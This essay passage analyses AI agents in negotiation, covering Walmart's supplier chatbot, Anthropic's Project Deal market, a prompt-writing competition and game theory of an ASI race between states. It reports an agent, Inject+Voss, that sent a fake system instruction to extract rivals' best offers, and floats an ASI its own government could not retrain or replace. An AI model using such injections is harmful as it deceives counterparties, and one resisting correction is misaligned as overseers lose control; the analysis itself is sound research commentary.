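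Most of the public figures on Walmart's use of AI negotiation come from Pactum, which supplies the software. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports Pactum's statement that its chatbot let Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once and save 3% on average. The chatbot handled smaller contracts for equipment that Walmart uses rather than goods it sells, and closed deals in days instead of weeks. About 75% of suppliers preferred it to a human negotiator.

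These figures show that automated bargaining is practical, but not that it prevents failures to settle. Some of the 3% may have come out of the suppliers' profits, which would make that part a transfer rather than a gain. Suppliers preferred a chatbot to a person, which suggests that mostly people negotiated for them, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when both sides use AI.

### A market run by agents

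Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that negotiated for both buyers and sellers of real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled in the office's messaging system without asking the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

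There was little risk of broken promises in this market, because the employees were colleagues who had agreed in advance to carry out the deals, and Anthropic itself settled the money by adjusting the gift cards it paid out afterwards. The number of deals doesn't show how many profitable trades the agents missed. The agents traded without human approval, and one bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic says that this lack of approval doesn't reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents.

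In a hidden part of the experiment, Anthropic ran four copies of the market, only one of which counted. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees with Opus made about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

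The employees didn't seem to notice a difference between Opus and Haiku deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. A principal who can't tell a good deal from a bad one will have trouble knowing when to override its agent, so human approval may protect it less than it expects.

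A firm with a weaker agent may still reach a deal, but at a worse price. Stanford HAI reports that in simulated retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have against an equally capable agent.

More capable models don't always bargain better. In the supply-chain games of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, when buyer and seller used the same model, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's highly capable flagship kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' flagships. A firm could therefore do well using a model to buy and badly using the same model to sell.

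### What a principal can change with a prompt

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), people competed by writing prompts for agents that all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The 2025 draft covers about 120,000 negotiations. The final paper covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

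In the draft, another model rated how much each prompt emphasized warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals. In the negotiations over several issues, they also earned more overall, even though they earned less than others in the deals they completed. Dominant agents took more from completed deals, but those deals created less value for the two sides combined.

One participant told an agent to use "ruthless tactics" and care only about winning. Its counterparts walked away so often that it struggled to gain much. Schelling had allowed for this, noting that an enraged seller might refuse to sell a house out of spite. Committing to a hard position works only against an opponent that compares what it would get with and without a deal. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less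 when the other side has very poor alternatives and so has to keep negotiating.

These are correlations, because participants chose their own prompts and the warm prompts may also have been better in other ways. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. That market was much smaller, so a modest effect could have gone undetected, but newer models may also be less easily swayed by an aggressive opponent.

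The competition also showed that an agent can get private information without giving the other side a reason to share it. An agent called Inject+Voss sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking its counterpart to list three offers, from its opening one to its "best and final", and promising that the answers would stay hidden. Inject+Voss claimed more value than any other agent in the draft's results, so many agents evidently complied. Its counterparts rated the experience among the worst 4% of the competition.

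A house buyer can give an AI agent a $16,000 limit without revealing that the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The agent then cannot leak the higher figure, which protects the buyer and makes the limit more credible. But the agent would also reject a price of $17,000, which the buyer would have been better off accepting. *Who Should Know What?* describes the same dilemma for a buyer who wants to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if necessary. The agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away, but a seller who learned it could raise the price.

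The overall winner reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for both the value it created and the value it claimed. At least against these opponents, it did not have to give up a good share of the value to reach deals. It was prompted to work out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating, and the prompt included safeguards to keep that analysis secret.

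### The AI race as a power shift

Governments can't rely on a court to enforce their agreements, and AI may change the balance of power between them. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to a race for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. The first country to build ASI might grow much faster than the rest of the world, invent new weapons or learn how to prevent nuclear retaliation. Delaney thinks a country that builds ASI alone is more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that other countries could no longer constrain it.

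Such a country could break any treaty it had signed, because nobody could punish it. Its rivals would prefer a share of the wealth from ASI to the risk of nuclear war, but they couldn't count on getting that share, so they might attack before the ASI existed. Delaney calls this a pre-emptive war, though in the terms used here it would be preventive. Private information adds to the danger, because satellites can show the size of a rival's data centers but not which algorithms run in them or how capable its unreleased models are.

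The two-period example can show how much depends on Delaney's estimate. In its original form, two equal powers never fight. But if an advantage from ASI lasted for decades, the future would be worth far more than the present. Suppose today's stake is worth 1 and tomorrow's is worth 10, and A has an even chance of winning a war today. If there is no war, B builds ASI. With probability d, this lets B take everything tomorrow. Otherwise, the two sides stay evenly matched. A war today or tomorrow reduces each side's payoff by c.

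Fighting today is worth 5.5 − c to A. Peace is worth at most 1 + (1 − d) × (5 − c), which A gets if B gives up all of today's stake and B also makes tomorrow's offer. A therefore attacks if c is below 4.5 and d is above 0.5 ÷ (5 − c).

| Cost of war to each side | A attacks if it thinks a decisive advantage is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 50% |
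| 4.5 or more | (never attacks) |

If A shares Delaney's estimate, it attacks even when each side will lose 4 in the war, which is more than a third of everything at stake. Only a war as destructive as the one in the last row deters it. The numbers are illustrative, and the thresholds would be higher if the future mattered less.

One reader who had investigated the question replied to Delaney that the chance of a decisive advantage is below 10%. This reader thinks the military capabilities people expect from ASI would not reliably prevent nuclear retaliation. If A agreed, it would not attack at any of the costs in the table, so disagreement over this one probability is enough to decide between war and peace in the example. A's choice depends on what its leaders believe, and the same reader expects governments to be skeptical.

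Another reader expects even ASI to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that spread slowly and out of sight. Rivals would then react as they did when armies adopted computers, rather than as they did to nuclear weapons. That would make a preventive war less likely, since A can't fight to stop a shift in power it doesn't notice, though it wouldn't protect A from the shift.

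The argument is also weaker if nobody knows who will win the race, because the danger comes when one side is clearly ahead. Suppose ASI is certain to bring a decisive advantage but A and B are equally likely to get it first. If they split today's stake and wait, each can expect 5.5, compared with 5.5 − c from fighting.

Delaney suggests two ways to make promises about ASI more credible. One is better lie detection, which could show that leaders sincerely intend to keep a treaty. But they may later be tempted to break it, or someone else may be governing the country by then. The other is an ASI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. This would reduce the power shift itself, but only if the government couldn't retrain or replace the system. A government that could would have the same credibility problem as the house buyer who can overrule their agent.

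### What the United States and China could verify

The United States and China have made only modest agreements. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents, with the next exchange of views due by November. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these measures include no enforcement or verification and leave the balance of AI power unchanged. Lonergan considers them confidence-building measures, which may lower the risk of accidental escalation.

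That is a reasonable use for cheap talk, since both governments would want to avoid an accidental war. But as in Payne's simulated crises, a state would have little reason to believe a rival's claim that an escalation was accidental. The dialogue also doesn't address the problem Delaney describes.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a more demanding agreement. Each country would have to declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computation on covered chips. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint body would compare these with chip inventories and could ask for access if something looked wrong. The chips might use cryptography to certify how their owners had used them without revealing details of the training.

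The main difficulty is that the access one side needs for reassurance can expose the other side's secrets. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also be spies. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley argues that with AI, solving one such problem can make another worse. For example, better AI analysis of a side's records would catch more violations but also extract more secrets.

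Programs that disclose information only on agreed conditions, or delete what they have observed, might ease this conflict. But neither these programs nor monitoring by itself prevents a power shift. Monitoring could prevent a war that A would start on a false suspicion. It could also deter B from racing in secret, if A would learn of a violation early enough to respond.

Daley acknowledges that a leader who expects a durable and decisive advantage has no reason to accept monitoring, and that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. The agreement is plausible only if both countries expect any lead to be small or temporary, which is also when they least fear a decisive power shift.

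Martin and Kelly (2026) see less conflict between US and Chinese interests than some others do. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If each country does best by holding back as long as the other does, they mainly need confidence in each other's restraint, which monitoring could provide. But if either would do better by racing ahead while the other held back, they need a way to stop or punish the winner after it has won.

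### Matching remedies to causes

A remedy for one cause of failure often does nothing about another, and some remedies can make other causes worse. For instance, full disclosure helped many agents settle when bargaining over one item but reduced the gains from trade in auctions. The table covers both firms and states, though firms can usually get agreements enforced more easily.

| Cause of failure | What addresses it | What doesn't |
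|---|---|---|
| Private information | Proof of the hidden fact, in a form the other side can't exploit | Unsupported claims, enforcement alone, greater intelligence |
| Power shift | An enforcer or program that the rising side can't override later, or a limit on its growth that is hard to reverse | Sincere promises, monitoring alone, a mediator that the rising side can abandon |
| First-strike advantage | Enforced restraint, or defenses that make surprise less useful | Pledges not to attack |
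| Mutual distrust, where each side would keep the peace if it expected the other to | Messages, and monitoring of what each side does | Proof of strength or of the cost of fighting |
| A principal that can override its agent | Instructions that the other side can see and the principal can't change until it has carried out the deal | Showing today's prompt, using a more capable agent |
| Incompatible commitments | A delay before commitments become binding, or an agreement to accept a simulated result | Stronger commitment devices |
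| Bargaining habits and misjudgment | Tests against varied opponents, a better model, automatic checks for loss-making deals | Enforced promises, full disclosure by itself |
| A badly specified goal | A corrected prompt or scoring rule | Disclosure, or a more capable agent with the same goal |
| A missed deadline | A visible clock and instructions to watch it | Disclosure, enforcement of the final deal |
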